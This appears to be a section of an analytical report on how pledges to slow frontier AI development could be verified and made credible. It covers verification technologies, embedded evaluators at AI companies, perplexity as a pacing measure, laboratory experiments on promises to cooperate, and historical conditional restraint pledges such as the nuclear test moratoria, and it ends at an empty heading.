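| Abilities of a model | Both sides run agreed tests inside protected hardware | Basic versions soon, though current chips may not withstand a determined state |
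| Almost any claim | Interviews with staff and programmes for whistleblowers | Strong precedent already exists |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to do so very soon, but that most of the methods they studied need years of research first. Both can be true because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A government that admits inspectors to its data centres can offer fairly good evidence now, while one that wants to keep them out may have to wait for better hardware.

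The location of the chips is the easiest fact to verify. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can track the chips from the factory, which Scher and Thiergart think is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. It is harder to show that known chips are not training a forbidden model. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres as well as the largest ones. Better algorithms also let developers get the same abilities from less computing power, so a computing limit that was strict when the parties signed can become loose.

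Negotiators sometimes settle for the limit they can check, as they did in 1963 when they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. For AI, the obvious candidate is a limit on the size of a model's initial training run. Scher and Thiergart use this measure mainly as a proxy for danger, and expect that a future agreement may also have to cover later training and the everyday running of models. Monitoring every copy of a model in use is a much larger task, though it would be easier if strong security kept the model inside a few closely watched data centres.

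The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China leaves time to develop such tools. In the version that *Agreements Have a Clock* uses, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A pause in the next year or two would have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras, company records and people willing to talk.

### Whether verification makes sudden defection easier

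An agreement that only verifies compliance leaves every party able to cheat. In *Part III* of a study of secure processors for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare this kind of agreement with one in which the chips enforce the rules. Under enforcement, a chip would block the training of a forbidden model, and no state could change the rules alone. Under verification, each state reports what its chips are doing but can switch all of them to forbidden work at any time. If a verification agreement collapsed, both sides could rush to use methods they had ruled out as too dangerous.

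Aarne and Petrie reply that the same freedom protects the other side. Its chips are unrestricted too, so it can start racing as soon as it discovers the breach, and the first to defect gains only a small lead. Under enforcement, a state that secretly found a way around the rules could race while its rival's chips stayed restricted. The reply fits well with the results in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where a delay of just one or two months in restarting makes the agreement end much sooner.

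They put the argument into a short formula. Let joint restraint be worth 1 to each side, winning a race *W*, and losing it 0. Let *q* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, also worth 0, and *v* the chance that the first side to defect would win a race that avoided catastrophe. Defection is a bad bet when

*W*(1 − *q*)*v* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state should keep the agreement unless defecting first would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. If the other side notices quickly, that chance should stay close to one half. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and even a small head start may tempt the state to defect.

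In the printed study, Aarne and Petrie state that cooperation is stable, however large the advantage of defecting first, once the risk exceeds 1/*W*, but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*W*. For *W* = 1.5 the correct threshold is one third, not two thirds, which favours agreements more than they claim. But the formula also treats losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe, a simplification, since Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat by other people to destruction by AI. Counting that preference makes racing somewhat more attractive.

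Their reply fails if a state could win, or do irreparable damage, before its rival could react. With near-constant monitoring, the state would have to do this within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. People who expect AI to improve itself very rapidly may disagree, and for them a promise backed only by verification is worth less.

Each side must also trust the equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply overlapping parts of the secure processor, so that neither has to trust the other's work, or could design it together and justify every choice. They think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but high assurance would take longer.

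### Evaluators inside companies

Companies can let outsiders check their promises without waiting for a treaty or a new kind of chip. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic made the commitment alone and asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

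The access began within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also acting as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use internal tools.

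Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions. It can, however, make them remove sensitive information. Anthropic says that some facts could help malicious users and that others, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see this material and then give the public their reasoned conclusions.

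The first results came on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

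On the same day, the evaluators publicly disagreed with their host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A rival should give this disagreement some weight, because outsiders would learn little from evaluators who always agreed with the company.

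*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR itself had disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify many of the METR people with such ties.

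That criticism appeared in September, before the evaluators had started. Their disagreement in November answers part of the charge about independence, but not the one about authority, because Anthropic can still end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. This weakness is less serious than it sounds for a promise to slow down. If a company expelled its evaluators during a joint slowdown, its rivals would have good reason to suspect a breach and could respond at once. It would be more dangerous for a company to quietly keep the evaluators away from one project, which six people may struggle to notice.

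The larger gap is that evaluators at Anthropic cannot tell the company what other developers are doing. They can help OpenAI or a Chinese developer judge whether Anthropic has slowed, which may encourage a conditional cooperator to follow. But Anthropic pledged in June to slow if others verifiably did the same, and evaluators in its own offices cannot establish whether that condition holds.

Giving evaluators the same access at other developers would close this gap. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that doesn't necessarily mean the same access at every company. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that legislation require embedded evaluators and limit how fast companies may let AI improve itself. If the same organisation worked inside every frontier developer,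 it could tell each one whether the others were keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how their models work. Redactions would then do less harm, since rivals would need to trust a short verdict but wouldn't need to see the evidence behind it.

### Choosing what to measure

Evaluators can confirm that a developer has slowed only if everyone agrees on how to measure speed. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). He also published OpenAI's own figures, even though they give competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

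Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The measure applies to a model after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous quantities of text. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next fragment rose from about 37% to 47%.

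Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a specified milestone. Limiting loss has an advantage over limiting computing power because loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which let a developer build a better model from the same chips. One METR employee made this point in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Another employee called perplexity a natural quantity to limit.

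Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It welcomed the disclosure, published its own curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that the two curves cannot be compared, because each company measures its models on its own private computer code. A model can score better simply because the code is easier to predict.

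An outside evaluator could partly solve this by testing every developer's models on the same hidden text. Different models also divide text into fragments of different sizes, which distorts the comparison, though measuring loss per character would reduce the distortion. Mowshowitz argues that the figures are useful even before anyone can compare them across companies, because they show how fast each company's own models are improving. Each developer could therefore promise to slow down by limiting the fall in its own loss, provided that it never changed the test.

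The more basic objection is that pretraining is only part of how a model becomes capable. Developers follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and teaches it to reason through problems and complete tasks. In Kaplan's figures, as The Rupture Brief reports them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, and a limit based on loss would have missed almost all of the improvement.

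A cap on pretraining alone could also change what developers work on. Kaplan expects that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

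A developer could therefore keep a promise about perplexity and still pull ahead, and honest evaluators with full access would report no breach. Testing finished models would catch more of this progress, but tests of dangerous abilities are still unreliable and give results only after training ends. OpenAI's proposal already allows for measurements besides loss. A rival would have more reason to slow in return if the promise covered pretraining, reinforcement learning and the abilities of finished models, and if the same outside evaluators measured all three at every company.

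## What laboratory experiments show about promises to cooperate

If outside evaluators cannot confirm that a developer has slowed, its rival has to decide whether to believe the promise without their help. Aumann argued that in a stag hunt a listener learns nothing from a promise to cooperate, because the speaker wants to be believed whatever it plans to do. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help anyway. Economists have tested this by paying students to play such games, with and without the chance to make promises first.

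### Promises that both sides would want to keep

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's argument as part of an experiment with 252 students in Barcelona. In its stag hunts, two players each earned 90 points if both cooperated and 70 if both played safe. A player who played safe while the partner cooperated earned 80, so everyone wanted their partner to cooperate whatever they planned to do themselves. A player who cooperated alone earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. In the version with 50, cooperating has the higher expected score only if a player is more than two-thirds confident that the partner will cooperate, the same threshold as in the AI stag hunt. In the version with 0, the threshold is seven-eighths.

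Each student played ten rounds, with partners reshuffled at random. 66 students played with messages, which meant that one member of each pair completed the sentence "I intend to play" by hand before both chose. These students cooperated in 91% of their choices, compared with 35% for the 84 who played without messages. Speakers promised to cooperate 95% of the time and kept 94% of those promises, and listeners responded by cooperating just as often. Results were almost the same in all three versions, even though the versions require quite different levels of confidence.

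A similar experiment in Manchester had very different results. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had 160 students play ten rounds, each against a new opponent. Half of the students could send messages, with both players typing their intentions at the same time. Two players who cooperated earned 1,000 points each, and a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. In one game, playing safe earned 800 whatever the partner did, so a player who meant to play safe gained nothing by lying. In the other, playing safe earned 900 if the partner cooperated and 700 otherwise, so a player who meant to play safe could gain by promising to cooperate.

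When both players promised to cooperate, both did so 93% of the time in the first game, but only 25% of the time in the self-serving one. Students promised to cooperate about equally often in the two games, but broke their promises more often in the self-serving one. Cooperating in that game also requires more confidence that the partner will cooperate (seven-eighths rather than four-fifths), but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap, because students played the two games similarly when they could not talk.

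| Experiment | Who could speak | Is the promise self-serving? | Both cooperated, without messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness, three stag hunts | One player | Yes | 16% | 86% |
| Clark and colleagues, safe choice always earns 800 | Both players | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, safe choice earns 900 or 700 | Both players | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, same payoffs as the row above | One player | Yes | Not tested | 84% |

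The last row comes from a follow-up in which Charness gave 24 Barcelona students the self-serving payoffs from Manchester. They cooperated nearly as often as the other Barcelona students, so the payoffs cannot explain why the two experiments had different results. The remaining possible explanations are the different students, the handwritten messages, and the fact that only one player communicated.

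Letting both players speak can increase cooperation. In an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues, which Charness describes, both players cooperated in 90% of later rounds when both could speak and in 53% when only one could. But promises in that game were not self-serving. When promises are self-serving, each player has to consider why the other wants to be believed and how the other will interpret the player's own promise, which may be enough to bring back Aumann's doubts. Rival AI developers usually each make their own statement, as the Manchester students did, so the less encouraging Manchester result may be the better guide to their pledges.

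Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion that it matters whether a speaker has already chosen. Another 36 students played with the order reversed, so that speakers committed to a move before sending the message, and listeners knew this. Speakers still promised to cooperate 82% of the time, but kept only 57% of those promises. Results varied widely between groups. In one group of six, players cooperated in all 60 choices that followed a promise, while in another they did so in 3 of 46. Whether promises worked seems to have depended on what each group had come to expect.

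People may not promise to cooperate even when their promises would be believed. In a third Manchester game, a player who meant to play safe earned 900 if the partner also played safe and only 700 if the partner cooperated, so deceiving the partner would have lowered the player's own earnings. When both players promised to cooperate, both did so on 18 of 25 occasions. But only about half of all messages announced cooperation, and most pairs settled on playing safe, which earned them 900 of a possible 1,000. Clark and colleagues calculated that, given how others behaved, announcing cooperation would have been worthwhile only if the payoff when both played safe had been below about 850. Developers who think a joint slowdown is only slightly better than a race may likewise not propose one, even if their rivals would believe them.

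### When breaking the promise pays

Promises were far less effective in the prisoner's dilemma. Charness had 18 students play a version in which a player earned 120 points for defecting against a cooperative partner and 90 if both cooperated. Speakers promised to cooperate 79% of the time and kept 10% of those promises. Listeners rarely trusted the promises and cooperated after only 8% of them. Both players cooperated in just 2 of 90 pairings.

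Students in Pittsburgh were more honest than those in Barcelona. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, ran 13 sessions of 20 students each. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose from 22% without messages to 40% when one player in each pair could send one, and speakers kept about half of their promises to cooperate. One likely reason is that lying gained them much less than it did in Barcelona, since exploiting a cooperative partner earned 80 points instead of 70. If the same is true of AI developers, promises between those determined to race may have some value when a lead is worth only slightly more than joint restraint, but very little when it is worth a lot more.

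In other sessions, listeners received no promise but saw what their partner had done in the previous round, against somebody else. This also raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to 40%. Players whose previous choice was visible to their partner cooperated 63% of the time if they had cooperated in that round, and 22% if they had not. Past actions matched the next choice 72% of the time, and messages only 63%. In the stag hunt, messages matched the next choice 89% of the time, and past actions 80%. That game does not test Aumann's argument, because a player who chose the safe option earned the same whatever the partner did.

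A rival judging an AI developer's pledge can usually consider both the promise and the developer's record. Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, gave another 240 students both kinds of information. In half of the sessions, listeners also saw what the speaker had promised the previous partner, so they could tell whether the speaker had lied.

The extra information did not raise cooperation above the level reached with a message or a past action alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was 35% when listeners saw the promise and the last action, and 39% when they could also detect lies. Players did well when a promise matched the speaker's last action, but little better than players with no information when the two conflicted. A developer that has been racing hard therefore can't expect much from a promise to slow down, even a sincere one.

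Exposing lies made speakers somewhat more truthful, raising the share of accurate messages in the prisoner's dilemma from 56% to 64%. It also made speakers' past actions a better guide to what they would do next. Speakers who had cooperated in the previous round cooperated again 77% of the time, while those who had not cooperated did so 14% of the time. An AI developer's record is harder to interpret, because listeners in the laboratory saw one clear choice made in the same game a few minutes earlier.

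### Promises that carry themselves out

Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma could, instead of making a promise, give a computer the instruction "cooperate if my partner has given you this instruction too", and the computer then made both moves. With the Barcelona payoffs, two players who gave the instruction would earn 90 each. If only one did, both would play safe and earn 70. Nobody could earn 120 by exploiting a partner or be left with 10 by being exploited. A player would lose nothing by giving the instruction and might gain 20, even if they would have broken an ordinary promise.

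Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Reischmann and co-authors have studied "conditional contribution mechanisms", which extend this idea to groups. Each member states how much others must contribute before they will contribute too, and the mechanism carries out the contributions that meet everyone's conditions. Members don't have to trust each other to keep their word, but they still need to expect each other to take part. If each member thinks the others will refuse, none of them gains by stating a condition, and everyone may stay out.

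No computer can automatically slow down a whole company. AI chips that block forbidden training runs would come closest, but they would not stop research on algorithms or the release of finished models. Researchers who signed the proposed strike pledge would still have to walk out themselves if it took effect. Most restraint pledges therefore leave those who make them as free to break them as the students in Barcelona were.

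### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Some pledges concern a shared danger that becomes catastrophic past a threshold. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied such pledges with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought too few chips to avoid a catastrophe, every member lost €15. Before buying chips, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

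When students knew their group needed 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups avoided the catastrophe. All 10 groups did so in a treatment where the threshold was known but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. In both treatments, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Two students bought far fewer, and each caused their group to fail.

When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Students pledged slightly more than before, almost 16 chips each on average, but bought fewer than 8. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold avoided the catastrophe, whether or not they knew how large the loss would be.

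The incentives explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, a student in a group where everyone else buys 15 chips can save nearly €5 by leaving out the expensive ones, but is then certain to lose €15. This makes the game a stag hunt. When the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. An expensive chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05. Because the same chip is worth €2 to the ten students together, uncertainty about the threshold makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

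Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* varied how wide the uncertainty was. The success rates below for that experiment come from Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. The middle column follows from the payoffs.

| Where the threshold could lie | What one more expensive chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
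|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the chip that reaches the threshold | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Because an expensive chip costs €1, cooperation should become much harder once the range exceeds about 16 chips, and it broke down at roughly that point.

Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether better information partway through could help groups that started out uncertain about the threshold. They put 240 people in Australia into groups of six and gave each person $40 to contribute or keep over ten rounds. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of what they had left. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 avoided catastrophe 90% of the time. Groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance on average. Narrowing the range to $84–$156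 halfway through did not help; the chance was 38%. Narrowing it to $108–$132 instead raised contributions in the remaining rounds and brought the chance to 61%, but with ten groups in each treatment, luck could explain that improvement.

AI developers do not know what level of capability would make a catastrophe likely. A developer considering another large training run can reasonably think that it will probably not cause a disaster, and if it did, most of the harm would fall on other people. The Magdeburg results suggest that disagreement about where the danger begins may undermine pledges more than disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be.

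An agreed limit alone would not recreate the conditions of a known threshold. Groups facing an uncertain threshold proposed more ambitious targets on average (166 chips, compared with 152 when the threshold was known), but missing the target had no consequence of its own. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that a treaty could impose one, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. A limit on AI capabilities would similarly need a penalty for crossing it, such as a forfeit or a believable threat by rivals to resume racing.

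The comparison with climate is imperfect because each country's restraint makes little difference to total emissions, whereas the danger from AI may depend mainly on the most capable model. If so, a leading developer that holds back may prevent much of the danger, giving it a stronger reason to keep its pledge than the students had. But one developer that continues could also undo everyone else's restraint, as the two students who broke their pledges did in their groups.

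### Letting the group judge each pledge

Public criticism might help to keep promises honest. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* with 195 students, in groups of five that faced an uncertain threshold. Each group set a target, and its members made pledges and then contributed in two stages. In some groups, members also graded one another on the German school scale, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

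Grading raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. Contributions rose most when students knew that the grades would follow their final contributions. They were then 19% higher than without grading, and the average chance of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%, but even this increase in contributions was not quite statistically significant.

When students had only the pledges to go on, they gave better grades to people who pledged more. Once they had seen the first contributions, the pledges no longer affected the grades. At the end, when two people had contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more tended to get the worse grade.

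Students who pledged little almost always contributed little, whereas those who pledged a lot only sometimes contributed a lot. A rival may therefore learn more from a developer's refusal to pledge than from a pledge. Refusal is weaker evidence for AI developers than for the students, since a developer might refuse because the terms are vague or it doubts anyone could check compliance.

Early free riding also hurt cooperation. The six least successful groups averaged 1.7 members who contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage, while the eleven most successful had almost none. Barrett and Dannenberg found that other members cut their contributions after seeing this, as one would expect of conditional cooperators.

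### How far the results carry over to AI

The students in these experiments earned only about £8 on average in Manchester and $25 in Pittsburgh, so an honest player gave up very little. AI developers may have billions of dollars at stake, and governments may be risking their security. Larger stakes increase both the gain from deceiving a rival and the loss from wrongly trusting one. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold for developers and states, though the contrast between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma probably does.

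Students also learned the outcome of each round quickly and could try again. Without messages, cooperation in the Barcelona stag hunts fell from 55–60% in the first two rounds to 35–40% in the last two. In Manchester, the share of messages promising to cooperate rose from 66% in the first round to 88% by the fourth. A developer may have to wait months to learn whether a rival kept its word, and may get only one or two attempts. The 2012 climate experiment, where each group played once, is closer to this than the games with ten rounds.

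The students played anonymously, which probably made promises easier to break because they didn't risk their reputations, as a company does when it breaks a public pledge. But they also decided for themselves and acted within minutes, whereas a company's leaders and aims may change before it has to keep its promise.

The most important difference is that the students knew everyone's payoffs. Those in Barcelona could see whether they were playing a stag hunt, where speakers kept 94% of their promises to cooperate, or a prisoner's dilemma, where they kept 10%. A rival hearing an AI developer's pledge cannot tell which game the developer thinks it is playing. If the Barcelona rates applied and both games were equally likely, the rival should expect the developer to keep its promise 52% of the time, which is below the two-thirds confidence the rival needs in the AI stag hunt. To reach two-thirds,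 the rival would have to be about 67% sure that the developer was a conditional cooperator.

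## How conditional restraint pledges between states have fared

Governments have made conditional restraint pledges to one another with their security at stake, often without knowing what the other side wanted. The table compares five cases from before the AI race.

| Promise | Was it conditional? | Could others see compliance? | Did the speaker move first? | Did the other side follow? | How did it end? |
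|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Yes, on both sides | Yes in the atmosphere, not for small underground tests | The Soviet Union did, briefly | Yes, after seven months | The Soviet Union resumed after almost 34 months |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–1987 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | The Soviet Union resumed after almost 19 months |
| American and Soviet nuclear cuts, 1991 | Mostly not | Partly | The United States did | Yes, within eight days | Both made deep cuts, but some Russian ones remain in doubt |
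| European Union's offer of a 30% emissions cut by 2020 | Yes, beyond the first 20% | Yes for emissions, but "comparable" effort was a matter of opinion | Yes, with the first 20% | Not enough to satisfy the EU | The EU never adopted the higher target |
| Ban on biological weapons, 1972 | Only through a right to withdraw | No | The United States did, in 1969 | On paper only | Russia admitted the breach in 1992 |

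### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet parliament, the Supreme Soviet, announced that the country would stop testing nuclear weapons. It called on the United States and Britain to stop too, and reserved the right to resume if they did not. The pledge required little sacrifice at the time, because Soviet scientists had just finished a series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin a long one in the Pacific. The United States went ahead with its series, and the Soviet Union resumed testing by the end of September.

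President Dwight Eisenhower made his own offer on August 22. The United States would stop testing for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union tested. Any extension would depend on a working inspection system and on progress in wider arms control. Both sides then hurried to finish the tests they could. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before the talks opened on October 31, and the Soviet Union tested twice in the first days after they opened.

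Those two tests released Eisenhower from his promise. He said so on November 7, but added that the United States would hold off testing for the time being, and the Soviet Union then stopped. The moratorium survived its first week because the United States did not treat the Soviet breach as final.

The conditions for resuming nuclear tests soon diverged. In August 1959, the United States extended its pause to the end of the year, and Britain said it would not test while the talks remained useful. The Soviet Union promised not to resume unless "the Western powers" did. In December, Eisenhower declared that the United States would be free to test from January 1, 1960, and promised only to announce any test beforehand. The Soviet promise still depended on Western restraint.

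France was a Western power but had no part in the talks. It tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union warned in May that French tests might force it to resume testing, and at the end of August it announced that it would, blaming France and Western threats over Berlin. Neither the United States nor Britain had resumed testing. Whether the Soviet Union broke its word depends on whether its pledge's condition covered France. A pledge to slow AI leaves the same kind of question open if it doesn't name the rivals that have to join.

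Other countries could easily detect the Soviet tests, which began on September 1, but not the preparations for them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July that testing would resume in the autumn, and they carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The Americans resumed underground testing within two weeks but were not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. President John F. Kennedy concluded that the United States should "never … offer again an uninspected moratorium".

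His remark is a little unfair, since the promise kept three nuclear powers from testing for almost three years without any inspectors, but he identified a real weakness. Detecting a breach at once does little good if the cheater has spent months preparing while its rival has let its own preparations lapse. Similarly, an AI developer that had promised not to start a large training run could buy the chips, collect the data and test the methods on smaller models without breaking its promise.

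The two sides also had to decide what counted as a test. During the moratorium, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. The US government decided that these were not weapons tests, and nobody outside it could review that decision.

In June 1963 Kennedy made another conditional promise, that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that banned the tests they could detect most easily but still allowed underground testing.

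### When the other side did not follow

Mikhail Gorbachev, then the new Soviet leader, stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He did so without waiting for the United States to stop its own. The pause would last until January 1, 1986, and would continue after that for as long as the United States also refrained from testing. The offer resembles the trial pause that Geoffrey Irving recommends to AI companies.

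The United States carried out more than 20 nuclear tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Reagan administration said the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, which made it a determined racer on testing. The administration also doubted that it could verify a ban, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests.

Gorbachev weakened his threat to resume nuclear testing by failing to carry it out. He extended the Soviet pause four times during 1986, once after declaring that an American test had released him from it. By then Washington had good reason to expect the pause to continue even if American tests did, and so had no reason to stop them. He finally announced that Soviet tests would resume after the first American test of 1987. That test came on February 3, and the Soviet Union tested on February 26.

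The pause did influence other Americans. In 1986, the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union did the same, though it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that let American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. The administration's objection about verification became harder to defend, but the administration preferred to keep testing even without that objection.

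Gorbachev tried again on October 5, 1991, with a one-year moratorium, and this time other states followed. Russia under Boris Yeltsin kept the moratorium, France suspended its tests in April 1992, and that autumn the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt. The offer was much the same as in 1985, but the Cold War had ended and the United States had far less use for new warheads. The contrast suggests the rival's interests mattered more than the wording of the promise or the sacrifice it involved.

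Congress also wrote a conditional promise into law, barring the United States from nuclear testing after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested first. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which lifted the prohibition, but as in November 1958, the United States did not use its escape clause to resume testing.

### Why the 1991 cuts drew a quick reply

In July 1990, NATO offered to remove all its nuclear artillery shells from Europe if the Soviet Union did the same, once negotiations on short-range weapons began. Those negotiations had produced nothing by September 27, 1991, when President George H. W. Bush decided not to wait for them any longer. He announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads around the world, take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, and end the round-the-clock alert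 of its bombers.

Bush called for a Soviet reply but did not make these steps depend on one. Gorbachev answered on October 5 with similar cuts to Soviet artillery, short-range missiles and naval weapons. He also offered to go further with some naval and air force weapons if the United States did the same. Yeltsin added more cuts in January 1992.

The sequence fits Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance, but the quick reply may not be due only to one side going first, because the situation had changed as much as the method. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, had dissolved, so American artillery shells in Germany no longer had a plausible target. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, both governments worried about who might gain control of Soviet warheads scattered across 15 republics. Each wanted the other to collect and destroy these weapons, and each had much less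 reason than before to keep its own. These conditions match the easiest form of the stag hunt, in which a side has little to lose by moving first.

The 1991 promises had no provisions for verification, which is part of why the two sides could act in days rather than years. That omission later made it hard to confirm whether they had kept their promises. Russia reported cutting its tactical weapons by about three quarters, but American officials have since said that it never finished some of the promised cuts. Neither side had declared how many weapons it started with, so outsiders cannot check either claim.

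### An offer that nobody took up

In March 2007, European Union leaders committed the EU to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20% from their 1990 level by 2020, regardless of what other countries did. They promised to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries made "comparable" cuts and the richer developing countries contributed adequately.

The EU repeated the offer before and after the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, but decided that other countries' pledges did not meet its condition and never adopted the higher target. Other governments could verify European emissions in annual reports. The difficulty was that nobody had defined "comparable" effort. A country could measure effort by the size of the cut, its cost, emissions per person or distance from a previous trend, and each measure favoured different countries. The EU was also the only judge of whether others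 had done enough.

The extra ten percentage points may also have been too small an incentive. The United States and China were not going to rewrite their energy policies to get Europe to cut emissions by another 10% of its 1990 level. A conditional promise gives a rival a reason to act only if the rival values what it will get in return. A pledge from an AI developer well behind the frontier would have the same problem, since the leaders would gain little if that developer slowed down in return.

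By 2020, the 27 countries now in the EU had cut their emissions by about 31%, partly because of the pandemic. The higher target was evidently less of a sacrifice than governments had feared when they made it conditional. In July 2010, the British, French and German ministers responsible for climate had argued that Europe should adopt it without waiting for others. The condition may therefore have delayed a cut that was in Europe's interest anyway.

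### A breach that stayed hidden

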